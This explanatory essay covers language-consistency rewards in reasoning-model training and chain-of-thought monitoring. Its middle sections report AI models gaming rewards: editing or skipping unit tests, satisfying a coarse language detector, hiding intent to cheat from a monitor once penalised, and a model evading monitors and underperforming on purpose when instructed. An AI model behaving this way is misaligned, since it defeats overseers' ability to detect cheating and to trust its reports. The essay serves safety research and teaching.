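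Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each output, a program removed formulas and code blocks, and a classifier identified the language of the question, the reasoning and the answer separately. If all three matched, the output earned a bonus of 0.1, compared with 0.1 for the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. Mistral also told the model in its prompt to write in the user's language.

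With these values, the four outputs in the earlier example would total 1.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, assuming the classifier detected the mixing. A correct answer in the wrong language would always score far above a wrong answer in the right one. The bonus is also all or nothing, so a few English words in a French trace would probably not reduce the model's reward. The bonus therefore does little to discourage scattered foreign words, but it avoids penalising a model for every borrowed technical term.

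Mistral also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation and normalized across a larger batch of outputs. If all four answers are correct and two earn the language bonus, the differences from the mean are only ±0.05 before the batch normalization. In the mixed group above, they run from −0.5 to +0.5, so language has a tenth as much influence in the all-correct group as the combined rewards have in the mixed one. Under DeepSeek's original formula, the two influences were nearly equal. Mistral compared several ways of normalizing and found no significant difference in performance or length, but it did not report their effect on language.

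DeepSeek later dropped the division too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, and lists a language consistency reward beside an outcome reward and a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. If the language reward is the same fraction as in R1, the outputs in the all-correct example now have advantages of ±0.15 instead of ±1. The length penalty may also help, since it would lower the reward of a model that pads its reasoning to dilute foreign words.

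The V3.2 recipe includes another way to keep the language consistent, which doesn't involve scoring the reasoning. Top-p sampling excludes the least probable tokens when the model writes its training outputs. DeepSeek recorded which tokens were excluded and applied the same exclusions when it updated the model, so that both steps used the same set of tokens. It reports that combining top-p sampling with these matched exclusions "effectively preserves language consistency". A likely reason is that a switch often begins with an improbable word in another language, and training cannot reinforce a word the model never samples. This agrees with the Ukrainian experiment in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, where excluding improbable words kept most of Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian.

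*Think Natively* (2025) describes a stricter reward, used to train the model M-Thinker to reason in the language of the question. The reward is 0 if a language detector finds only that language in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise. M-Thinker also received a reward for reasoning that agreed with an English trace on the same problem, because the researchers treated the model's English reasoning as a reliable standard.

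*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker often wrote poor reasoning containing many Chinese and English words, even though the reward in theory leaves no room for mixing. In one example, repeated fragments of Thai surround mathematical expressions. The researchers conclude that the model learned to hack the language reward by inserting enough of the target language to satisfy a coarse detector, while relying on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to earn the reward for agreement.

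The researchers inferred this explanation from M-Thinker's outputs, and they had an interest in finding its weaknesses because it was a competing method in their study. Still, the outputs show that a strict rule can be evaded when the program that checks it misses violations. DeepSeek's fraction would have been harder to satisfy in this way, because every English word would have lowered it, although a model could still raise it by padding.

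*Pen-Strategist* (2026), a smaller example, applies a language reward to a model that plans penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on computer systems to find their weaknesses. Its GRPO training awards 1 for output in English, 0 for any other language and −1 for empty output. The penalty closes a loophole, since an empty output contains no foreign words. The training adds this score to rewards for format, length and the quality of the strategy, so language can count for as much as in DeepSeek's recipe, even though the score is much cruder.

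### How much accuracy does a fixed language cost?

How much performance a model loses depends partly on how well it already reasons in the language it has to use. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this by testing six models, four of them distilled from R1, on 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. First they only asked each model to think in a particular language. Then they started its chain of thought for it with a sentence in that language saying it would do so.

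The simple request often failed. When asked to reason in French about AIME problems written in French, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model produced almost 97% of its traces in English. With the opening sentence, the share of this model's AIME traces in the requested language rose from 46.3% to 97.9% across all 11 languages, but its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40.3% to 33.4%, but rose slightly on easier grade-school arithmetic, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

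Qi and colleagues say the loss shrinks as models get larger, but their results only partly support this. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost about a third of its AIME accuracy, while the distilled versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost roughly half. But in the other family they tested, Skywork-OR1, the larger model lost 13.8 points on GPQA and the smaller one lost only 3.2.

These losses are much bigger than the one DeepSeek reported, but they come from a different intervention. An opening sentence forces a model into a language only when it answers, while a language reward gives it thousands of training steps to learn to reason in that language. The averages also include languages in which these models had little practice, whereas DeepSeek's training questions were all in Chinese or English. Qi and colleagues also trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on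 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. These versions followed the requested language more often, but accuracy still fell. This was too little training to show what a full course of reinforcement learning could achieve.

Magistral gives a better idea of how a model performs after longer training with a language reward. Mistral translated AIME 2024 into six languages and had the model both reason and answer in each one. It scored 73.6% in English, between 65.0% and 69.3% in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may explain the gap, but adds that its base model had a roughly similar one, which would mean that most of the gap existed before the language reward. Mistral's claim that the reward maintained reasoning performance is plausible, but the paper's ablations do not include a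 run without the reward. The multilingual scores also do not show how well the model would have answered French questions if it could have reasoned in English.

The earlier experiments that kept QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese and Llama to Ukrainian also suggest that the loss in performance depends on the languages involved. Both kept the model from using a language in which it reasoned well, and Li and colleagues urge caution about rigid language constraints. A developer who only wants English reasoning for English questions has much less reason to expect a large loss.

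Whether a larger loss is worth accepting depends on who needs to read the trace. Qi and colleagues consider the language of the reasoning as important as accuracy, because users can check only reasoning they understand. That argument applies less to an automated monitor that handles many languages.

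## Can training on the visible reasoning hide reward hacking?

A monitor that handles many languages can still catch only what the chain of thought reveals. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports two experiments at OpenAI. In the first, a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and caught most instances of two common reward hacks. In the second, the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and the model learned to hack without revealing it in its reasoning.

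### What the monitor caught

The first experiment used OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It was learning to program by reinforcement learning. In each task it received a code repository and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests (short programs that each check one part of the code) passed. The set-up had flaws, and during training the model found two ways to earn the reward without writing the feature, both of which spread to nearly every task.

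The monitor was GPT-4o, a chat model much weaker at programming than the model it monitored. The researchers gave it no special training and simply asked it, in a prompt, whether the solution edited tests, skipped them or hard-coded answers. One version of the monitor read everything, and another read only the model's actions and final outputs. The two hacks left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and count how many each monitor had caught. They also tried a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini.

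| Monitor | What it read | First hack caught | Second hack caught | Both hacks together | Flags that matched either hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain of thought, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Access to the chain of thought cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The last column understates the monitors' accuracy because they were looking for any kind of cheating, but a correct flag for some third hack counts as a mistake here. The drop from 81% to 77% is therefore poor evidence that reading the reasoning caused more false alarms.

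GPT-4o's results show that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, but GPT-4o-mini caught very little reward hacking. It often returned no verdict, so Baker and colleagues suspect it had trouble following long instructions.

The 95% figure applies to two hacks that were so common that people would soon have noticed them anyway. OpenAI's staff spotted the first at about the same time as the monitor, but the monitor detected the second before they did. It also flagged rarer hacks that worked on only one problem. There was no independent count of these, so nobody knows how many it missed. The researchers say they came across few hacks it had not flagged. In the two failures they describe in detail, the monitor identified the suspicious behaviour but classed it as acceptable, in one case because the model had also done some of the real work.

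Monitoring worked less well on simple hacks that need no deliberate reasoning, such as using a trigger phrase that raises the score from a learned reward model. The model being trained can learn such a hack without writing down a reason for it.

### When the verdict counts towards the reward

If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, a developer might reasonably want to penalise such plans during training. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced reasoning model with the same kind of programming task. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, they left one easy hack open by letting the model edit the tests, although its prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they restored the original versions. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, so the true rate may have been higher.

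The monitor was GPT-4o again, but this time the researchers showed it only the chain of thought, without the model's actions, to isolate the penalty's effect on the reasoning.

A baseline model was first trained with a reward for passing the tests. As training went on, it cheated more often and wrote its plans more openly in its reasoning. This openness let the monitor, which had not changed, catch nearly all of the cheating by the middle of training.

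A second model earned the reward only if its solution passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It produced more genuine solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less. But it still cheated at what the researchers call "a fairly high rate", and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the penalty had almost eliminated cheating. The researchers knew otherwise only because they could restore the original tests.

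In the published example from this second model, the reasoning consists of short, rather confusing notes about where a bug might be, with no elaborate cover story. The model then changes a test so that it passes trivially. Half a sentence near the end of the notes mentions that the test could be adapted to fit the code's behaviour. This might have made a careful reader suspicious, but the notes contain nothing as explicit as the baseline model's statement that it would skip all the tests.

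### Light and heavy optimization

The penalty helped early in training but was harmful later. To compare the two models fairly, Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished solutions, which did not affect training. They let each model try a problem up to 32 times and took the first solution whose reasoning the monitor accepted.

Early in training, even with this filter applied, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. The filter had almost no effect on the penalised model, which had already learned to write reasoning that the monitor would accept.

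With the filter, the baseline model often used all 32 attempts by the middle of training without producing a solution that the monitor accepted. A company using the filter in a product would have caught the cheating but would have had no answer to give the user on many problems.

Other developers can't tell from these results how much of a penalty is safe, because the point a quarter of the way through this run can't be carried over to another model, task or reward. To stop in time, they would also need an independent measure of cheating, such as the restored tests. Without one, they would see the number of flags fall both while the model was improving and after its reasoning had stopped revealing the cheating.

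### Why the statement can disappear while the hack remains

A model that is penalised for saying it intends to hack can avoid the penalty by no longer hacking or by no longer mentioning the hack. The GRPO formula shows why training may favour both, although OpenAI may not have used that algorithm.

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a programming task, and 10 of them pass the tests. Two of the 10 are genuine, seven are hacks that the model describes in its chain of thought, and one is a hack that it doesn't mention there. Each solution earns a reward of 1 or 0.

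| Solution | Number | Advantage when only the tests count | Advantage when the monitor must also accept the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2 | +0.77 | +2.08 |
| Announced hack | 7 | +0.77 | −0.48 |
| Unannounced hack | 1 | +0.77 | +2.08 |
| Fails the tests | 6 | −1.29 | −0.48 |

Training on the tests alone reinforces all 10 passing solutions equally, and most of them are hacks. Adding the monitor makes the announced hacks less probable, as the developer wants. But it also gives the unannounced hack the same large advantage as the two genuine solutions, because all three pass the tests without triggering the monitor.

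The effect of further training depends on whether genuine solutions or unannounced hacks are easier for the model to produce. In this group, genuine solutions outnumber unannounced hacks by two to one, so the update mainly encourages honest work. On a harder problem, the model might find no genuine solution in 16 attempts. A single unannounced hack would then be the only rewarded output and would get an even larger advantage. This could explain why the penalty helped OpenAI's model at first and why unannounced cheating took over later, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

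OpenAI describes its model as learning to hide its intent, but this can happen without the model planning a deception. Chance differences in wording would be enough to start it, because some hacks happen to come without an explicit statement of intent, and the reward favors those. The results don't show whether, after many updates, the model still represents the plan to cheat somewhere in its internal activity or has acquired a habit of editing tests without any such plan.

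The monitor raises fewer flags whether the model cheats less or just stops mentioning its cheating in its reasoning, so a drop in flags doesn't show which happened. In OpenAI's experiment, the model cheated less than the baseline and also stopped mentioning most of the cheating that remained.

A better monitor would reduce the problem but not remove it. If a monitor catches 95% of hacks, the reward favours the other 5%. Baker and colleagues point out that using a monitor only to filter finished solutions has a similar effect, since any hacks that get through will be the kind it misses. Reinforcement learning can also make those hacks more common if they are easier to learn than honest solutions.

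The researchers distinguish this loss of information from text that a monitor can't interpret, such as French reasoning given to an English-only monitor. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing from the text, or nobody may have built a good enough monitor yet. DeepSeek's language consistency reward addresses the French case, but it can't restore a plan that the model never wrote down.

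### How far the result reaches

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that editing a test is a very simple hack and would have been obvious to a monitor that could see the model's actions. They also think more complex hacks might be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, in which case a penalty could not remove the evidence so easily. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer who monitors both reasoning and actions would miss a sophisticated attack.

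The researchers still expect the problem to grow. Models that write no chain of thought are already fairly capable, and larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more before they have to write anything. With enough training, a model might also develop a private language and use it for complex hacks. Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect on open models.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), recommends that developers of frontier reasoning models avoid "strong supervision" of the chain of thought. It acknowledges that light supervision can make a model more capable and better behaved, but advises "extreme caution" because developers would find it hard to tell when the model had begun to hide its intent. The advice is provisional, as OpenAI hopes someone will find a way to optimize the reasoning directly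 without causing models to hide their intent.

OpenAI did not define how much supervision counts as strong. Its example is a reward that discourages thoughts about reward hacking, but the warning covers optimizing the chain of thought to meet "specific criteria" in general, which, read literally, could include a reward for staying in one language. The experiment tested only the penalty for suspicious content, so it doesn't show whether milder rewards have the same effect.

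For companies that want to show users the reasoning, OpenAI suggests leaving the original alone and having a separate model summarise it or remove unsuitable material. This could have met part of DeepSeek's product-driven aim for R1, because a separate model can turn a disorganised or mixed-language trace into something a user can follow while a monitor reads the original. However, the summary would be only as trustworthy as the model that wrote it, and it wouldn't help someone who needed to check the original reasoning.

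A separate summary can't replace a penalty that makes the model itself more capable or better behaved. If a developer gives up such a penalty to protect monitoring, the lost performance is part of what Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. Shorter chains of thought are cheaper to run but give a monitor less to read, so the tax could also include higher running costs.

This advice conflicts with an older argument for process supervision, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning when it leads to a correct answer, so many researchers had regarded process supervision as the safer method. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might still apply it to only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest unrestricted for monitoring.

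### When a model has to reason aloud

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including several of the OpenAI researchers behind the March experiments, described more broadly what makes monitoring possible and what could undermine it. They distinguish two reasons why a model's plans may appear in its chain of thought. The model may need to write them down to complete the task, or it may tend to write them down even when it doesn't need to.

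Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer, a network design in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer cannot return to an earlier one within the same pass. To use that result in an earlier layer, the model has to write a token, which then enters the stack from the beginning. Any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps must therefore go through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

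This should make monitoring more reliable for dangerous actions that require long planning. People still might not understand the text, since a model could in principle give its tokens meanings of its own. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't do this, because the models learned to write from human language. A model could also write the harmless parts of a long plan in its chain of thought and work out the incriminating parts internally.

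On easier tasks the model tends to reason aloud but doesn't need to, and training can weaken that tendency without making the model less able to do the task. The hack in OpenAI's second experiment is one of these easier tasks, because changing a test takes little thought. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can suppress optional statements, but much weaker evidence about reasoning that the model can't do without. Korbak and colleagues add that nobody knows how much existing monitors succeed because models need to reason aloud and how much because they tend to.

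They describe several threats to monitoring, including direct supervision of the reasoning, as in the OpenAI experiment, and the drift away from readable language that outcome rewards allow. Earlier experiments had already found this drift in language models.

These two threats make it hard to give simple advice about readability. Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded avoids direct pressure on it but lets it drift away from ordinary language. A reward for keeping it in ordinary language is itself a form of direct supervision.

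A reward can also affect reasoning it never scores. The same network weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may make the reasoning look good too. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, it can influence their ratings, and therefore a reward model trained on those ratings, even if that model reads only the answers. Even repairing faulty tasks can exert slight pressure, because when developers fix only the hacks a monitor finds, the remaining tasks still reward the hacks it misses. Baker and colleagues had raised the same concern about OpenAI's practice, though they had found no evidence of the effect.

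Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably use process supervision on a model's reasoning if it greatly improved the model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only a little. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve monitoring in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, the developer might choose to release an earlier version.

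They make no recommendation about showing the chain of thought to users. Publishing it would let outsiders notice problems, but it would also give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look safe. DeepSeek already applied this kind of pressure with a harmlessness reward model that scored R1's chain of thought along with its answer, but it did not test whether this affected monitoring.

### Companies that graded the reasoning by mistake

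To leave the chain of thought unsupervised, a developer has to keep it away from every system that sets the reward. This has proved difficult because a large company trains on many kinds of task, often with a language model as the grader, and one faulty set-up can pass the reasoning to the grader along with the answer.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the nonprofit AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes three such cases at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end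 of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed even earlier, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research says that checking the exact input to the grader in 100 random samples would probably have revealed the largest error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

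Redwood's article also praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. But OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of grading, ran it on past training and found that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of the consequences. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories (the model's complete attempts at a task).

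Unlike the monitor in the 2025 experiment, these graders were not asked to penalise suspicious thoughts. They were scoring the work for other purposes but could see the reasoning, which may or may not have affected the scores.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm, mainly because access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

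Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. The review gives the hypothetical example of a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower score each time. That would be only 15 trajectories in every million, but training on this scale might include enough of them to teach the model to leave such thoughts out. Its ordinary reasoning and monitorability score would look the same.

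The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind. If it had, a monitor might still catch the model trying to do something harmful. Researchers would be more likely to lose early evidence about the model's goals, which could have shown them that something was wrong with it.

OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Training might change rare admissions of bad intent at a different speed, which the experiments did not test.

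Accidental grading may not be the most important problem. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the grading errors are the main cause. He thinks these models do not sharply separate their thinking from their final output, so training that improves the output also shapes the thinking. If he is right, hiding the chain of thought from graders helps but is far from enough.

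### Monitorability in recent models

In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned for a long time could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor but more expensive to run.

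When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo reported that, according to the system card, merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

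These tests mainly show what Astra can do when instructed to, and OpenAI says the model is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect if the model still has to write down its longer plans.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less. OpenAI's other evaluations also point to better behaviour, so the improvement may well be real, but a lower flag count is weaker evidence when the model has become harder to monitor.

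Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, said the company was still investigating why monitorability fell. In a post quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, he said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring has "no good substitute now".

Astra's design also changed, which makes it harder to blame any particular reward for its lower monitorability, so that decline is not evidence that someone graded its chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more steps of reasoning before it has to write a token, so it may have less need to write out its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune were more concerned that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until the reasoning became completely opaque. They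 were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

OpenAI's safety procedures have since become more demanding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Such tests could reveal a decline in monitorability caused by a new architecture or by imitation of older models. A rule against grading the chain of thought would not prevent that decline. The tests could still miss the rare omissions that worried Redwood, because they can measure only the kinds of statement their designers thought to look for.

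## What do the books, courses and explanatory essays say, and do they warn?

By the spring of 2025, DeepSeek had published an account of its language reward, and OpenAI had published advice against strongly optimizing the chain of thought. The general guides drew more on DeepSeek's account. Lambert's *RLHF Book* and Hugging Face's *Understanding the DeepSeek R1 Paper*, a chapter of the company's online course on language models, treat readable reasoning as a convenience for users. Neither the course chapter nor the book's chapters on reasoning and over-optimization warn that training on the reasoning can hide reward hacking. Weng's *Why We Think* (2025) gives this warning. Some works for readers interested in AI safety do too, but they mostly cover oversight rather than how to run the training.

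### Language switching in the RLHF Book

The RLHF Book is mainly about learning from human preferences. Lambert covers RLVR because readers need to know how the stages of post-training fit together, and he gives it one main chapter. An omission there matters less than it would in a manual devoted to RLVR.

Lambert mentions language switching in two places. One is a list of common practices for training reasoning models, where he describes language consistency rewards as similar to format rewards and says their purpose is "a better and more predictable user experience". The two developers he cites had similar aims. DeepSeek called its readable style product-driven, and Mistral wanted its models to reason in the user's language. Lambert doesn't claim that the reward helps anyone oversee the model.

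The other place is the chapter on regularization, which covers ways to stop a model from changing too much during training. There Lambert lists language switching among the signs that optimization has gone "off the rails", along with repeated text, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a very wrong answer. The usual safeguard is a penalty for diverging from a reference model. This penalty grows large when the trained model often writes words to which the reference model gives a low probability, such as a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence.

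Suppose the reference model gives a Chinese word a probability of 0.1% at some point in a trace, and the trained model gives it 10%. The penalty for that word is the logarithm of the ratio, about 4.6, multiplied by the penalty's weight. At R1-Zero's weight of 0.001, that is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A penalty this small would do little to discourage an occasional switch. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty entirely so that the model can explore more. A developer can therefore remove one restraint on language switching and then add a language reward to replace it. Lambert lists both practices but doesn't connect them.

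Filtering problems by difficulty, another practice on the list, affects how strongly a language reward acts. Lambert explains that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. With a language reward, however, a group of 16 answers that are all correct or all wrong can still produce an update from language alone.

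Filtering makes groups with all-correct or all-wrong answers rare at first. At a success rate of 80%, all 16 answers are correct about 2.8% of the time, and at 20% all 16 are wrong equally often. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, unless the developer also filters during training. A filter that drops every all-correct group also removes the pressure that language differences create there, but one that drops only groups in which every advantage is zero keeps all-correct groups whose answers differ in language, because those differences make the advantages nonzero.

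The entry on language rewards doesn't mention DeepSeek's finding that the reward slightly lowered performance. Lambert refers readers to an earlier chapter for an overview of R1's recipe. He also cautions that the list is a reference rather than an optimal recipe, partly because developers may use techniques they don't report.

### Does a general warning about over-optimization cover hiding?

Lambert devotes a chapter to over-optimization, in which optimizing a stand-in for the real goal first improves performance on the real goal and then worsens it. He describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one reward model to train a language model and kept the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

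Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model, but is much less worried about it with verifiable rewards. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the book's chapter on RLVR, he writes that most set-ups for mathematics and code use no reward model because models are "robust to over-optimization in these domains".

This is reasonable for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, but it is too broad for programming, as the hacks in OpenAI's first experiment show. According to *SafeRLHub*, an interactive teaching resource on the safety of reinforcement learning, models trained like R1-Zero are more prone to reward hacking than ordinary language models because they have many chances during training to explore what earns a reward. How much they find depends on the checker, since a code repository with editable tests leaves far more to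 exploit than an exact match with the number 77.

The over-optimization chapter could still help a reader work out why rewarding a monitor's approval is risky. Lambert quotes a popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A monitor's count of flags is a measure of cheating, and OpenAI's penalty turned it into a target. The result resembles Lambert's description of over-optimization, because the penalty helped early in training and did harm later.

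However, the kind of check used in the 2022 experiment would not work here. In that experiment, a second reward model could reveal the problem because it scored the same answers by different standards. A second chain-of-thought monitor would read the same text as the first, so both could miss the cheating if the model no longer writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI's restored tests could reveal the cheating because they didn't depend on the reasoning. A reader who knows only the general warning might well add a second monitor and trust the result.

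In the regularization chapter, Lambert also describes a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues. They propose that when many solutions earn a high reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, an idea they call "RL's Razor". In their experiments, how far a model had moved from its starting point predicted how much it had forgotten about earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

If the same tendency applies when a monitor penalizes a model, it could help explain what happened at OpenAI. For a model that already cheats, leaving out a sentence about cheating may be a much smaller change than learning to solve a problem it can't yet solve. This is a conjecture, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not whether models hide their cheating, and Lambert discusses their work only to explain why reinforcement learning preserves old skills.

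His examples of over-optimization mostly concern text that users see. They include a chatbot that refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process and a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. Another is a model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores, a simple hack that a chain-of-thought monitor might miss even without any penalty.

### Monitoring without reading the chain of thought

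The RLHF Book does describe one kind of monitoring, which uses persona vectors, in its chapter on model character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a personality trait, such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers prompt the model to display the trait in some responses and suppress it in others, then subtract the average activity in the second set from the average in the first. They can then measure how far the model's activity points in that direction at the last token of a user's prompt. This predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the response, so a developer can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

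Because this method doesn't use the text of the reasoning, a model couldn't evade it simply by choosing different words. But the book presents it as a way to detect changes in personality and gives no evidence that it can detect a plan to cheat on a programming task.

Lambert also explains that developers can apply a persona vector during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring an unwanted trait. He doesn't discuss whether this would make the vector less useful for monitoring. A similar question arises with the chain of thought, since in both cases a developer would use the same signal to train a model and to check it.

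Elsewhere, the book treats the chain of thought mainly as a way to get better answers or as an expense. The evaluation chapter explains how to elicit reasoning and extract an answer from it. The discussion of tool use mentions that developers usually erase the reasoning between conversation turns to reduce the cost of running the model. In the August 2026 text, the chapters on reasoning, over-optimization, regularization, evaluation and character do not discuss chain-of-thought monitors or obfuscated reward hacking.

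### What changed between versions

An omission from the April 2025 version of the book would be understandable. The passage on language rewards in the August 2026 text must have been written later, because it cites Magistral, which Mistral published in June 2025. The reasoning chapter's table lists 26 models, 22 of them dated after the April version. The over-optimization chapter discusses the GPT-4o update from late April 2025, and the character chapter cites research from 2026.

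Lambert was still making small corrections in late 2026. In August, the text said that RLVR "gets its name" from going over the same data hundreds or thousands of times, which contradicted his own account of how the team chose the name. By early December, it said only that RLVR can involve that many passes. He also clarified which model a long training run had produced. The surrounding text still did not mention monitors.

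The experiment therefore came early enough to be included in these chapters, but the dates don't show why it is missing. Lambert may have thought it didn't belong in a book on human feedback, or may not have considered it.

### The lecture on reasoning models

The accompanying lecture, Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, is shorter and leaves out more. Its slide on R1-Zero shows the reward rising during training and presents the model as proof that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can produce chain-of-thought reasoning. It doesn't mention that the traces were hard to read.

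Lambert mentions language switching later, in a list of training choices where he recommends no particular formula. He describes the language reward as a way to "penalize language switching inside a trace" and adds that models "used to switch to Chinese or French while reasoning". The past tense makes the problem sound solved. R1 was trained with such a reward and still switched languages on 27% of the Chinese problems in Li and colleagues' comparison, although newer models may do better.

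The slides describe format rewards as a matter of "usability, not correctness". The distinction is helpful, but Lambert lists the language reward next without explaining that this reward depends on the words between the tags.

The lecture is as optimistic about over-optimization as the book. Lambert says developers usually remove the penalty for moving away from the reference model when they train on single-turn mathematics, because verifiable rewards resist over-optimization. He adds that the penalty is returning in longer agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, but attributes this to the need for stable training. The slides don't mention that such tasks also give a model more opportunities to tamper with its tests.

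The lecture ends with open questions about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, how far it can go without better pretraining data, and how its cost will grow, but none about oversight. The six lectures in the course outline cover chapters 1 to 9 of the book, and over-optimization isn't covered until chapter 14, so students who only follow the lectures may also miss much of the general warning.

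### Hugging Face's chapter on R1

Hugging Face hosts AI models and maintains TRL, a library for training them. Its course chapter on R1 simplifies DeepSeek's paper to prepare students to implement GRPO in the next chapter. A table describes R1-Zero as having "strong reasoning but readability issues" and R1 as having "better language consistency and readability". Students can infer that R1-Zero had a problem with language, but the chapter never explains that the model mixed English and Chinese.

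The chapter also leaves out the language reward. It attributes R1's readability to the first stage of training, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on carefully selected examples. It describes the rewards in the next stage, where DeepSeek added the language reward, as "directly tied to solution correctness".

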